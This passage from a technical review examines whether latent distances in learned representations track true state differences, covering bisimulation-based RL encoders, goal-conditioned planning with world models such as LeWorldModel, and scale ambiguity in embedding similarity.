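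reward difference = √( E[(r₁ − r₂)²] − Var(r₁) − Var(r₂) )

In the example, this is √(0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0, as it should be.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) applies the idea to a world model for planning. The world model's vector usually mixes information that matters for control with irrelevant visual detail. Another encoder maps that vector into a separate space, where a loss pulls distances towards the on-policy metric. The planner works in this space.

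### Separating the metric from everything else

These methods differ in more than their distances. DBC and RAP also learn to predict rewards and the next state's vector, SimSR learns to predict the next state's vector and normalises its vectors, and MICo does neither. We therefore can't isolate the effect of the distance by comparing their returns. Luo and colleagues rebuilt five methods on top of SAC: DBC, MICo, RAP, SimSR and DBC-normed, which is DBC with the cap on vector length. They compared these with plain SAC and with DeepMDP.

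The tests used 20 tasks in which the agent reads the robot's state as a list of numbers and 14 in which it sees images. Variations in noise brought the total to 370 settings. In the state-based tasks, Luo and colleagues added between 2 and 128 random numbers to the observation, or added 32 and varied their standard deviation from 0.2 to 8. In a harder version, a fixed random matrix mixed the noise with the robot's state, so that every number the agent read contained some of both. In the image tasks, the background was plain, random pixels, or a photograph or video in greyscale or colour. It filled between 93% and nearly 100% of the image.

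Earlier studies mostly trained agents with one set of background videos and tested them with another. An agent that fails that test may never have learned to ignore the background, or may have learned to ignore only the videos it trained with. Luo and colleagues ran most of their tests with the same kind of noise as in training, and tested new backgrounds separately.

They also measured the representation directly. For each observation, they generated others with the same robot state but different noise, and drew random observations for comparison. Their denoising factor is

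denoising factor = (D_random − D_same) / (D_random + D_same)

where D_same is the average latent distance to observations of the same state and D_random is the average distance to random ones. If these are 1 and 3, the factor is 0.5. It is 1 if noise never moves a vector, and 0 if changing the noise moves it as far as changing to a random observation.

The denoising factor measures only part of distance alignment, because it checks whether equivalent observations are close together but not whether different states are the right distance apart. In the corridor, an encoder that represented each cell by its position and ignored all noise would score 1, even though its distances would be a poor guide to differences in value.

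### How much of the gain comes from the metric?

SimSR had the highest returns and denoising factors on most tasks without images, and RAP had the highest returns on most image tasks. DBC consistently did worst, while plain SAC and DeepMDP did well in both groups. RAP's success is little evidence about whether training on behavioural distance helps, because Luo and colleagues used the settings from RAP's public code. These settings multiply the angle between two vectors by one millionth in the formula for latent distance, which Luo and colleagues say "almost disables metric learning".

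To find out why SimSR did so well, they focused on six tasks of varying difficulty, with 32 noise values at a standard deviation of 8. SimSR normalises its vectors, so they tried adding layer normalisation to every agent's encoder. This rescales the entries of each vector to have a fixed mean and variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. Averaging their results over the six tasks gives the following returns, out of a maximum of 1,000:

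| Agent | Loss on behavioural distance | Without layer normalisation | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | no | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | no | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | yes | 776 | 772 |

Without layer normalisation, SimSR scores 412 points more than DeepMDP. Adding layer normalisation to DeepMDP raises its score by 426 points, which closes the gap without a training loss based on behavioural distance. The metric might still contribute something within SimSR, since the two agents differ in other ways. But SimSR also learns to predict its next vector, as DeepMDP does, and performance fell sharply when Luo and colleagues removed this prediction loss from a basic version of SimSR.

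The comparison between DBC and DeepMDP is more direct because, in this study, DBC had the same prediction losses and the same kind of dynamics model as DeepMDP, plus a loss on behavioural distance. With layer normalisation, DBC scored 478 points lower than DeepMDP. DBC's version of the metric therefore seems to have hurt performance on these tasks, though a different weight on the behavioural distance loss might have changed the result.

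Returns are still an indirect test, because an agent with a better policy also visits different states, and the denoising factor depends on which states it visits. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a second encoder that the agent never used. A SAC agent collected the data using its own encoder, and the second encoder learned from the same data using only the loss under test, so neither the critic's loss nor the choice of actions could explain a difference between methods.

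In this isolated setting, encoders trained only on behavioural distance filtered out some noise, but less than an encoder trained only to predict its next vector. Combining the two losses generally did no better than prediction alone. Layer normalisation substantially improved the encoders trained on prediction, but only modestly improved those trained on behavioural distance. MICo scored low, as we would expect from a distance that can be positive between a state and itself. Luo and colleagues call the separate benefit of a metric loss "marginal", though their conclusion covers only noise filtering on six tasks.

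Prediction filters noise better than a behavioural-distance loss, even though the exact version of that loss would remove noise completely. Learning to predict the next vector doesn't require any particular distance between states, and an encoder could in principle do it while keeping every detail. Luo and colleagues suggest that prediction filters noise partly because the vector has limited space, so the encoder has to compress its input while keeping what it needs for prediction. Fresh random noise doesn't help predict anything, so the encoder can drop it to save space.

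### Where the gains under distraction hold up

DBC's poor performance here conflicts with the results of Zhang and colleagues, and their choice of methods to compare it with may explain part of the difference. On the simulated robots, they compared DBC mainly with agents that must represent the background because they reconstruct images or predict everything predictable in them. They left plain SAC out of those tests, but it did surprisingly well when they included it in the driving task. Luo and colleagues also found that greyscale video, the usual test in this field, was not much harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background. Even with unfamiliar greyscale videos, SAC's return fell only a little. Colour videos were a much harder test of generalisation, and every method did poorly with unfamiliar photographs.

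The strongest results in favour of behavioural distance come from tasks that combine distractions with sparse rewards. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's modified DBC solved the noisy pole task, where plain SAC failed. Luo and colleagues tested only a partial version of that method, DBC-normed, which leaves out the bonus rewards and the prediction of actions. However, bonus rewards help an agent to explore regardless of what its encoder learns, so the metric alone doesn't explain the success. MICo also did well with colour video in Luo and colleagues' tests. All of their experiments used SAC on continuous control tasks, mostly locomotion, and behavioural distance might be more useful with other learning methods or in games with discrete actions.

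Predictable distractions are another possible exception. An encoder trained to predict may keep information about a smoothly moving video, because each frame helps to predict the next. Under the exact bisimulation metric, a video that never affects the reward or the robot does not change any distances. DBC loses some of this advantage because it also trains its encoder to predict. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) attributes DBC's tendency to capture noise that is correlated over time to its predictive model.

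If the metric does shape the encoder, it also limits where the encoder is useful. Zhang and colleagues froze an encoder from a robot that had learned to walk and used it to train the robot to stand and to run. This worked, they explain, because all three tasks depend on much the same features. They expect the same encoder to fail if the robot has to pick up objects, since objects don't affect the reward for walking. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* similarly found, in experiments in a two-dimensional maze, that bisimulation representations mainly capture the features that the reward depends on. This suits a known reward but makes them less suitable for training an encoder before the task is known.

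## Does latent distance to a goal tell a planner how close it is?

Latent distance reflects how close a goal is when the goal is nearby, but often not when it is far away. In a simple two-room world, planners that relied on latent distance reached over 90% of goals 25 steps away, but under 30% of goals 75 or 100 steps away. When researchers changed only how the planner measured distance, planners using two of the same networks reached about 95% and 98% of the distant goals.

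The encoders in the previous section learned from rewards, but the planners here receive none. They are given an image of the goal and choose the actions whose predicted outcome has the smallest latent distance to that image. If latent distance misrepresents how far away the goal is, a planner can choose the wrong actions even when it predicts their outcomes perfectly.

### How a world model plans towards an image

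Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, introduced the world model behind most of these results. Its encoder turns each image into a vector of 192 numbers. Its predictor takes a vector and an action and outputs the next vector. Both learn together from recorded images and actions, with a loss that has two parts:

loss = ‖predicted next vector − actual next vector‖² + λ · SIGReg

The first part alone would lead to collapse. SIGReg prevents this by pushing the vectors towards a standard normal distribution in all 192 dimensions. Neither part of the loss requires the distance between two vectors to match the number of steps between the states they represent.

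To reach a goal, the planner does the following. The numbers are the settings that the two-room studies below used.

1. It encodes the current image and the goal image.
2. It samples 300 random action sequences, each 25 steps long.
3. It uses the predictor to work out the vector at the end of each sequence.
4. It scores each sequence by the squared Euclidean distance from that vector to the goal's vector.
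5. It keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest scores and samples 300 new ones that resemble them.
6. After 30 rounds, it carries out the resulting plan, takes a new image and starts again.

This search, called the cross-entropy method, scores 9,000 sequences for each plan using only latent distance.

Maes and colleagues tested the planner on four simulated tasks, with goals 25 steps away. It reached 96% of the goals in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, but only 87% in the two-room task, the simplest of the four, where two other world models did better. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg lowered the score because two-room images differ only in the position of a dot and are hard to spread over 192 dimensions.

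### Where latent distance stops rising

Singh examined a reproduction of LeWorldModel on the two-room task. The planner reached 47 of 50 goals that were 25 steps away, but only 13 of 50 that were 100 steps away.

The predictor's errors build up as it predicts further ahead, but they are probably not the cause, because it was accurate well beyond the 25 steps that the planner predicts at a time. When Singh ran the predictor forward on recorded episodes, its error after 25 steps was 9% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. After 75 steps, it was 19%.

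The planning cost was a more serious problem. Singh compared latent distance with straight-line distance in the rooms and got these results:

| True distance | Mean latent distance | Correlation within the band |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 | 0.668 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 | 0.182 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 | 0.115 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 | 0.104 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 | 0.122 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 | −0.029 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 | not given |
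| 150–300 | 19.93 | not given |

Latent distance has an overall correlation of 0.426 with actual distance to the goal, but it increases mostly near the goal. Its mean reaches 77% of its maximum within the first 20 units, barely changes after 80, and falls slightly after 120. States 80 and 200 units from the goal therefore have about the same latent distance on average.

By the formula given earlier for normally distributed vectors, two unrelated vectors of 192 numbers are about √(2 × 192) = 19.6 apart. The average latent distance levels off close to this figure beyond 40 units, so a planner can infer little more from it than that the two states are not neighbours. *Beyond a single latent space* describes the same flattening for distant states, and success fell similarly in its separate evaluation of LeWorldModel, from 61.5% at 50 steps to 27% at 100.

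The planner's failures fit this pattern. It reached every goal less than 60 units away, 37% of those between 60 and 100 units, and 6% of those between 100 and 140. In 26 of the 37 failures at 100 steps, the dot ended further from the goal than it started. Singh attributes this to the fall in latent distance at long range, which can reward moving away from the goal. But the average fall is only about 3%, and the dot could also drift the wrong way if latent distance were simply flat at that range.

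### Changing only the planning cost

The encoder's vectors still contained the dot's position. Singh trained a linear probe on the vectors for 350 positions and tested it on 150 others. The probe recovered position with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, and an average error of 1.7 units.

Singh then kept the encoder and predictor frozen and tried two replacements for the planning cost. The first is the distance between the positions that the probe decodes from the predicted vector and the goal's vector. With this cost, the planner reached 44 of the 50 distant goals (88%), including all 13 it had reached before.

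The second replacement is a small network that takes two vectors and estimates how many steps apart they are. It needs no position data, because it learns from pairs of frames in the same recorded episode, where the number of steps between them is known. When the planner minimized this estimate, it reached 49 of the 50 distant goals (98%). When Singh cut the time limit from 150 steps to 50, it still reached 92%, compared with 20% for squared latent distance.

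Neither replacement made a significant difference for goals 25 steps away, where the original cost, squared latent distance, already worked. The large gains at 100 steps show that the frozen network contained enough information for much better planning, and that squared latent distance was a poor way to use it.

### Distance across a wall

The step-counting network's estimates correlate less strongly with straight-line distance (0.819) than distances between the probe's decoded positions do (0.990). Singh attributes the network's better planning to measuring reachability, including the detour through the doorway.

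In the wall test described earlier, only the step estimates were higher on average for pairs on opposite sides of the wall than for equally distant pairs in the same room:

| Planning cost | Extra cost across the wall | Distant goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | −4% | 26% |
| Distance between decoded positions | 0% | 88% |
| Estimated steps | +24% | 98% |

Whether squared latent distance is lower or higher across the wall depends on how far apart the two points are. It was 13% lower across the wall for pairs 20 to 40 units apart and 2% higher for pairs 80 to 100 units apart. The distance between decoded positions can't reflect the wall because it is measured in a straight line.

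The ordering in the table fits the explanation, but the evidence that counting steps beats decoding positions is weak. The difference is five goals out of 50, and a paired significance test on these totals would give a p-value of at least 0.06. Both methods beat squared latent distance by far too much for the difference to be chance.

Singh also tested the weights that Maes and colleagues had released. Latent distances were flat in these too, and a probe could again read position well (R² 0.963). The planner reached 14% of distant goals using squared latent distance, 34% using estimated steps, and 70% using decoded positions.

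The step-counting network did worse here because it was trained on real vectors but used to score predicted ones. The released predictor made larger errors than Singh's, so its vectors were less like those of real images. The average error of the step estimates rose from 10.4 to 18.0 on its predicted vectors, but only from 12.5 to 12.9 with Singh's predictor. Including predicted vectors in the training data removed most of this difference, and the 34% already reflects that improvement. A linear probe is cruder but seems less affected by inaccurate predictions.

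These results come from one author and one environment, with a single training run for each set of weights. Position is also unusually easy to read in the two-room task because it is all that changes between images.

### Shortest paths between neighbouring vectors

You et al. independently trained LeWorldModel and tested it on the same task and three others. In the two-room task, they always put the start and the goal in different rooms. For individual goals, they mapped the planning cost at every permitted position. The cost was correctly low around the goal, but it was also low in some places far away. In three failures they examined, the dot stopped 83 to 109 pixels from the goal, in places where the cost was lower than in most of the arena.

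The earlier rank correlations (0.91 near the goal, −0.17 overall) come from one of these maps. They cover a single goal and use walking distance, so the negative correlation doesn't contradict Singh's positive one, which covers many pairs and uses straight-line distance.

You et al. propose that the vectors lie near a curved surface within the 192-dimensional space. Suppose an encoder places the positions along a corridor on three quarters of a circle with radius 1, with the goal at one end. The squared straight-line distance to the goal is 2 a quarter of the way round the circle, 4 halfway round, and 2 again at the far end. An agent starting at the far end must therefore cover two thirds of its route before the squared distance falls below its starting value. A planner that minimizes this distance but can't predict that far ahead will score staying put above making progress. Distance along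 the curve avoids this problem because it rises steadily from 0 at the goal to 4.7 at the far end.

To estimate distance along the surface, You and colleagues build a graph from 5,000 training images, each from a different episode. They connect two images if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours in latent space, and the length of the connection is their Euclidean distance. A standard algorithm then finds the shortest path between every pair of images. During planning, the cost of a predicted vector q for a goal vector g is

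cost = min over i and j of [ ‖q − vᵢ‖ + D(i, j) + ‖vⱼ − g‖ ]

where vᵢ is one of the four images nearest to q, vⱼ is one of the four nearest to g, and D(i, j) is the length of the shortest path between them. If q and g are close neighbours, the cost is simply their Euclidean distance. The method relies on latent distance only at short range, where it is trustworthy, and adds up many short distances to get a long one.

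The table gives the percentage of goals reached with each cost. Besides the two-room task and Push-T, it includes Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to reach a given pose, and Cube, a robot arm that moves a cube. For the last two columns, You et al. replaced the predictor with the simulator, so every prediction was exact, and used a smaller set of 100 start–goal pairs.

| Task and steps to the goal | Squared distance | Shortest path | Squared distance, exact predictions | Shortest path, exact predictions |
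|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-room, 25 | 91.4 | 99.8 | 84 | 100 |
| Two-room, 75 | 27.3 | 94.6 | 19 | 100 |
| Reacher, 25 | 99.6 | 99.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Reacher, 100 | 80.6 | 100.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Cube, 25 | 47.6 | 57.9 | 56 | 76 |
| Cube, 100 | 34.8 | 50.6 | 38 | 74 |
| Push-T, 25 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 94 | 95 |
| Push-T, 100 | 12.8 | 27.9 | 13 | 36 |

The gains are largest for distant goals, and they remain when predictions are exact. In the two-room task, exact predictions even made planning with squared distance slightly less successful. You et al. examined the 16 goals that this planner missed at 25 steps with exact predictions. In each case, moving straight from the stopping point towards the goal would at first have increased the squared latent distance. With the ordinary predictor, the planner reached 11 of these goals, possibly because prediction errors made the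 distance after a step in the right direction look smaller than it was.

A larger search didn't help much either. With four times as many candidate sequences, the planner using squared distance reached at most 3.2 percentage points more of the most distant goals on any task.

The graph might also help by penalizing predicted vectors that don't resemble any real image, which could stop the search from exploiting the predictor's errors. To check this, You and colleagues kept the graph's images but replaced the shortest path between them with a straight line. Success at 75 steps in the two-room task was then 41%, compared with 27% for squared distance and 95% for shortest paths. Most of the gain therefore comes from following the paths.

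The method usually fails when the planned path takes a shortcut through the wall. You et al. trained the network three times and built three graphs for each, and one of the nine graphs had two connections that crossed the wall. In that graph, the planner reached 16% of the 33 goals whose shortest path used one of these connections and 96% of the other 67. The method therefore needs neighbours in latent space to be close in the rooms too, which is less likely with fewer images or more neighbours per image.

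Shortest paths are also a weaker guide when objects have to make contact. Their rank correlation with physical distance was 0.94 in the two-room task and 0.99 for Reacher, but 0.75 for Cube and 0.55 for Push-T. The lower correlations may be partly due to the measure of physical distance, which only approximates the remaining work in Cube and Push-T. But an image of a gripper touching a cube also looks almost the same as one of a gripper a few millimetres away, even though only the touching gripper can lift the cube. The graph also gives the same distance in both directions, so it can't represent actions that are hard to undo.

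All the test goals came from episodes that the world model had seen in training, though the graphs excluded those episodes. You et al. did not test the method in unfamiliar environments. Other researchers instead retrain the encoder so that Euclidean distance reflects progress toward the goal.

### When the goal lies beyond the imagined steps

A distance can be correct and still be a poor objective for a planner to minimize. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm on 16 tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object. Its world models used frozen encoders that other groups had trained on large image or video datasets.

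They first tested how well latent distance ranks actions. At points in a successful demonstration, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random alternatives. The model predicted the states each sequence would lead to, and they scored the sequence by the smallest cosine distance between any of those states and a later frame of the demonstration. They called the ranking reliable if, on average, at most 10% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's.

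With five predicted steps, the ranking was reliable only for targets five to ten steps ahead, depending on the encoder, while the tasks took the expert 16 to 53 steps. Using a predictor 81 times larger didn't extend this range, and neither did replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance. For closing a drawer, with the target 20 steps ahead, about 75% of the random sequences scored better than the expert's, so the ranking was worse than chance.

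Alrasheed and colleagues then removed both possible sources of error in the world model by using the simulator to predict outcomes and scoring them by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their target positions. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target was twenty steps ahead instead of five. Latent distance can't have caused this drop, because the planner didn't use it. A likely reason is that reaching the target often requires increasing the true distance first. For example, the hand may have to move away from its final position to grasp an object.

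The ranking problem largely disappears when the model predicts far enough ahead to reach the target. When it predicted 20 steps towards a target 20 steps ahead, the expert's sequence ranked above every random one. With an image of the finished task as the goal, predicting 30 steps instead of five raised success from 30% to 47% for the same amount of computation. Intermediate goals five steps ahead raised it to 76%, but these came from an expert demonstration of the same episode, which a robot would not normally have.

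But a planner doesn't always have to imagine the whole route. Singh and You and colleagues kept the 25-step predictions and still reached nearly all goals 75 or 100 steps away in the two-room task, because their costs reflected how much of the route remained. A short prediction is enough if the cost falls as the agent makes progress, even during a detour. Otherwise, the planner has to predict far enough ahead to get past the detour.

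A planner's high success rate is weak evidence that latent distance ranks outcomes correctly, because replanning can make up for poor choices. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) carried out the candidate action sequences from planning with two other world models. Choosing among them by latent distance was better than chance on three of four tasks, but it often passed over a successful sequence that the search had already found. In a maze task, the planner reached 77.1% of goals with a single plan and 91.0% when it could replan along the way.

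### Which measurements go with planning success?

Researchers often judge a world model by what a probe can recover from its vectors. Maes and colleagues found that nonlinear probes recovered the positions of the agent and block in Push-T with correlations of at least 0.998, and the block's angle with a correlation of 0.990. But when You and colleagues tested the released weights on Push-T goals 100 steps away, a planner using squared latent distance reached only 12% of them.

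Wu and colleagues looked for a measurement that follows planning success more closely. Their VIScore multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

VIScore = erf( d / (2√2 · σ) ) × min( m / 82, 1 ) × (1 − p)

- **Veracity** uses the function erf to turn the ratio described earlier, the task's margin for success (d) divided by the typical prediction error (σ), into a score. A margin equal to the error gives 0.38, a margin twice as large gives 0.68, and one four times as large gives 0.95.
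- **Influence** depends on m, which measures on a logarithmic scale how many different outcomes the actions can produce that stand out from prediction error. Above 82, further increases don't count.
- **Sobriety** tests whether the search can exploit the model. Wu and colleagues take 64 points from expert episodes and set the state that the expert actually reached as the goal. The number p is the share of points at which a small search finds other actions with a lower predicted cost than the expert's.

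Wu and colleagues compared VIScore with probe accuracy, with m on its own, and with straightness, which measures how little the path of vectors bends over an episode. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with planning success. The first four columns cover saved versions of LeWorldModel and a close variant, from training runs that they had not used to set the score's constants. The last column covers world models trained with four other methods.

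| Measure | Push-T | Reacher | Two-room | All three tasks | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightness | 0.38 | −0.81 | −0.74 | −0.08 | 0.22 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| m on its own | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| VIScore | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

Within each task, both VIScore and m correlate more strongly with success than probe accuracy does. VIScore's main advantage over m is that its values are roughly comparable across tasks. It didn't work on Cube, where its correlation with success was −0.29, though success there varied too little between models to test any measure well. Wu and colleagues explain that success on Cube depends on whether the gripper catches the cube, which VIScore doesn't measure. They present VIScore as a way to diagnose a model and warn that a high score doesn't guarantee successful planning.

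Wu and colleagues did not include distance alignment in this comparison. Singh's study offers a small test of it, with four sets of two-room weights:

| Weights | Rank correlation of latent and true distance | Distant goals reached | One-step prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction, run 2 | 0.872 | 80% | 0.829 |
| Reproduction, run 0 | 0.846 | 66% | not given |
| Reproduction, main run | 0.445 | 26% | 0.116 |
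| Released by Maes and colleagues | 0.423 | 14% | 0.410 |

Success follows distance alignment exactly in these four cases. Singh claims that success also falls as predictions become more accurate, but the table doesn't fully support this, since the released weights have a larger error and a lower success rate than the main run. The two well-aligned networks also differed from the others in how many past frames they used, how they represented actions and how they scaled pixels. Any of these differences could have affected both alignment and success.

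## Why can a network hold the right information while its distances mislead?

A probe learns how much weight to give each direction in the latent space, while Euclidean distance weights every direction equally. If a quantity changes the vectors only slightly, a probe can still read it by giving that change a large weight, but the quantity will have little effect on distances.

Suppose a representation has two coordinates. One follows the lighting in a scene and typically varies by about 1. The other follows the angle of a block and typically varies by about 0.1. If the goal is at (0, 0), an outcome with the correct angle but different lighting might be at (1, 0), a squared distance of 1. An outcome with the same lighting but a badly turned block might be at (0, 0.3), a squared distance of 0.09. A planner that minimises latent distance would choose the badly turned block, even though a probe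 could recover the angle perfectly by multiplying the second coordinate by ten.

### How much each direction counts

Hu and colleagues quantify this by rotating the axes of the latent space to its principal directions, along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared differences along these directions. Let direction j have variance λⱼ, and let c and c′ be the coordinates of two independently drawn inputs, measured from the mean. Then

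E[(c − c′)²] = E[c²] + E[c′²] − 2E[c]E[c′] = 2λⱼ

The last term is zero because coordinates measured from the mean average to zero. A direction with 1% of the total variance therefore accounts for 1% of the average squared distance, no matter how important the information it carries is.

To show how far decoding and distance can come apart, Hu and colleagues construct an encoder with n dimensions, of which k carry the task's state. All coordinates are independent and normally distributed. The state coordinates are scaled by a factor α, and the others have variance 1. The squared latent distance is then A + α²B, where B is the squared distance between the states and A comes from the other dimensions. A and B are independent, with variances 8(n − k) and 8k, so

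correlation = α²Var(B) / √( Var(B) · (Var(A) + α⁴Var(B)) ) = 1 / √( 1 + (n − k)/(α⁴k) )

A linear probe can recover the state exactly for any α above zero by dividing by α. The table applies the formula to 192-dimensional vectors, the size LeWorldModel uses, with two dimensions carrying the state.

| Scale of the two state directions (α) | Their share of the average squared distance | Correlation of latent and state distance |
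|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09% | 0.009 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.38 |
| 4.5 | 17.6% | 0.90 |

Distances can track the state even when it makes up only a small part of them. At α = 4.5 the state contributes less than a fifth of the average, but the correlation is 0.90. The other 190 contributions largely average out, so their sum is nearly the same for every pair and has little effect on which pairs are further apart.

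LeWorldModel's protection against collapse, SIGReg, pushes all directions towards equal variance, which is the case α = 1. Real encoders don't fit the example exactly, because the state can affect many directions at once, often along a curve. In the two-room images only the dot's position changes, so the other directions have nothing irrelevant to represent. Hu and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.41 on these images.

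### Easy features get more of the variance

Variance is also a poor guide to how much a network uses a feature. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that classifies its input by two yes-or-no features, one easy to compute and one hard. It reads both from the same layer with a linear classifier, but the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5%. If each feature is present in half of the inputs, changing the easy one moves the average vector at least three times as far as changing the hard one.

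*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) attributes such differences partly to the order in which a network learns its features. Another part of the explanation is that a feature can be represented in more ways when it depends more nonlinearly on the input. Two networks could therefore compute the same functions but represent different pairs of inputs as similar.

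### Training distances to follow the task state

To test whether low weight in the distance harms planning, Hu and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM, a world model that uses a frozen encoder already trained on images. They used the four tasks from the last section and PointMaze, in which a ball has to reach a place in a maze. They measured how well a linear probe could read the task's state from each network, and how well latent distances between new frames matched differences in that state.

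| Task | Probe R², LeWorldModel | Probe R², DINO-WM | Rank correlation, LeWorldModel | Rank correlation, DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.923 | 0.867 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Reacher | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Cube | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Two-room | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

In Push-T, the probe recovers the state more accurately from LeWorldModel's vectors, but distances between DINO-WM's vectors reflect differences in state far better. Cube is a less clear example because LeWorldModel's vectors lack some of the information. Neither a linear probe nor a small nonlinear one could recover one of the two numbers that describe the gripper's rotation.

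Hu and colleagues then changed LeWorldModel's training so that its distances would follow the state. Their method, SCALE (State-Calibrated Latent Embeddings), adds the following calculation to each training step:

1. Sample 4,096 pairs of frames, half from within the same short clip and half from different episodes.
2. For each pair, compute the squared latent distance and the squared distance between the simulator's state variables, which have all been rescaled to the same spread.
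3. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists, and add 0.1 × (1 − correlation) to the loss.

A correlation ignores overall scale, so the new term affects only which pairs are further apart than others. Training requires the simulator's state, but planning still uses only images and takes no longer than before.

Any improvement in SCALE's planning might come from the extra state information rather than the distances. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a control with the same state variables but a different loss, which trained a small network to predict the state from each vector. They discarded this network after training. Because the small network can amplify weak coordinates, the control's loss makes the state easy to decode without giving it more weight in the distance.

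The table compares distance alignment, given as a rank correlation, with the percentage of goals reached. Goals were 25 steps away, and the planner used iCEM, a more efficient variant of the cross-entropy method. Each percentage is an average over five search sizes, from 30 to 9,000 candidate sequences per plan.

| Task | Alignment, original | Alignment, control | Alignment, SCALE | Success, original | Success, control | Success, SCALE |
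|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| Reacher | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 81.4 |
| Cube | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 64.3 | 68.4 | 70.8 |
| Two-room | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 82.5 | 83.3 | 92.7 |
| PointMaze | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 80.9 | 78.7 | 83.4 |

The alignment results fit the explanation well. The control hardly changed alignment, even though probes could recover the state from its vectors at least as well as from LeWorldModel's on every task. SCALE raised alignment on every task, and the state was easier to recover from its highest-variance directions than from LeWorldModel's.

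The planning results are more mixed. SCALE beat the original on all five tasks, and did so with the ordinary cross-entropy method too, though by only 0.3 percentage points on Reacher. But on Push-T the control did as well as SCALE, even though its alignment was 0.18 and SCALE's was 0.77. Hu and colleagues suggest that the control represents the block's position and angle more precisely. Both methods also reduced the world model's prediction error on Push-T, the control by 23% and SCALE by 21%, so better predictions could explain much of the gain for both.

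The two explanations are easier to separate in Cube, where the control reduced prediction error by 25% and SCALE by less than 1%, yet SCALE reached slightly more goals. SCALE's advantage over the control was largest in the two-room task, but that result is harder to interpret because SCALE also reduced prediction error much more than the control did there.

DINO-WM's results show that alignment alone isn't enough. It reached only 51.7% of the Push-T goals despite an alignment of 0.70, and its prediction error was about eight times LeWorldModel's. In PointMaze, its alignment was no better than LeWorldModel's, but it reached 90.4% of the goals.

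The weight given to the new term also matters. In a single training run on PointMaze, success was 80.2% without the term, 91.7% with a weight of 0.03 and 75.2% with a weight of 1. In the two-room task, success kept rising with the weight.

Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on how bad the planner's choice can be. Suppose it picks the best-looking of M candidates, and ρ is the correlation between latent and state distance to the goal for their real outcomes. The chosen outcome's squared state distance to the goal exceeds the best candidate's by at most

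2s√(M(1 − ρ)) + a term that grows with prediction error

where s is the standard deviation of the squared state distances. With 300 candidates and ρ = 0.9, the first term is about 11 standard deviations. Getting it below one would take a correlation above 0.999. The formula separates the two sources of error, but it is far too loose to predict a planner's success.

### Rescaling features without changing predictions

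In some models, training doesn't determine how much variance each direction has. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies models that recommend items, such as films, from a table X of which users chose which items. Each model gives every user and item a vector. It predicts a user's interest in an item by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

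The user vectors are the rows of XA, the item vectors are the rows of B, and the predictions are XABᵀ. Training looks for matrices A and B that make these predictions close to X while keeping some measure of size small. Two common versions of the loss are

penalty on the product: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

separate penalties: ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

With the penalty on the product, A and B enter the loss only through ABᵀ. We can therefore multiply each column of A by any non-zero number and divide the same column of B by that number. If D is the diagonal matrix of these numbers, the new product is

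(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = A · D · D⁻¹ · Bᵀ = ABᵀ

Neither the predictions nor the loss change, but the vectors do. Take two items and a user with two features each, and rescale only the first feature:

| Rescaling | Item 1 | Item 2 | User | Predicted scores | Cosine similarity of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 3) | 5 and −1 | 0 |
| Items × 10, user ÷ 10 | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | (0.2, 3) | 5 and −1 | 0.98 |
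| Items ÷ 10, user × 10 | (0.1, 1) | (0.1, −1) | (20, 3) | 5 and −1 | −0.98 |

The same model can therefore make the two items look nearly identical, unrelated or nearly opposite. Euclidean distance also depends on how the features are scaled. It stays at 2 here only because the items have the same first feature, and rescaling the second feature would change it.

Steck and colleagues found an extreme case in models with as many features as items. The best product then has the form VSVᵀ, where S is diagonal and the rows of V are at right angles to each other. The loss allows all of S to be included in A, which leaves B = V. Every pair of different items then has a cosine similarity of 0. Another scaling fits equally well but makes the similarities between users the same as those in the raw data.

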